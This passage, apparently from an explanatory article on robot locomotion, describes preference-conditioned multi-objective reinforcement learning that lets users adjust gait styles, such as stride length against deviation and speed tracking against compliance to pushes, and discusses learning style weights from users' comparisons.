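The strides span nearly the whole range between the 40 and 80 centimetres that the two invented teachers wanted, so each could have roughly the stride they prefer. However, the trade-off between stride length and deviation is uneven. Moving the setting a quarter of the way from the longest stride shortens the stride by 7 centimetres and reduces the deviation by 34, while the last quarter shortens it by 13 centimetres and reduces the deviation by only 6. The equal setting beats the conventional policy on both measures.

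The robot also changed its behaviour when the researchers switched the setting mid-task. On a real G1, the two extreme settings produced the expected difference between long strides and firm footing. Li and colleagues say the framework mainly suits tasks with two objectives. Users can't control the style reward from recorded movement or the other supporting terms.

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a different choice, between following a speed command and yielding to a person's push. When the robot has a command to walk forwards and someone pushes it sideways, an intermediate setting makes it walk diagonally. The remaining reward terms, including body height, energy and stability, are bundled under a single weight, which the researchers fix at 1 for evaluation, so a user can make the robot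 more compliant but can't choose between saving energy and standing taller.

### Finding an elegant setting

With these methods, an engineer no longer has to guess one set of style weights for everybody. The engineer still chooses which qualities people can adjust, how to measure them, and how much weight the task gets relative to them. Because the reward is still a weighted sum, some gaits may be impossible to select at any setting.

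Users may not know which setting looks elegant, either. Adjusting five style weights in steps of 10% gives 1,001 combinations, and *One Policy, Many Styles* used no human raters to find out which ones people like.

The system could instead learn the weights from a user's choices between clips. Adikari and colleagues describe an earlier system, Promptable Behaviors, that infers a user's weights from comparisons, demonstrations or written instructions, using a policy that already accepts weights. This should need far fewer answers than learning a whole reward function, since five weights that add up to 1 leave only four numbers to find. But the search can only find the best walk that the five terms allow. If a viewer cares most about how the robot carries its head, none of the 1,001 combinations rewards that.
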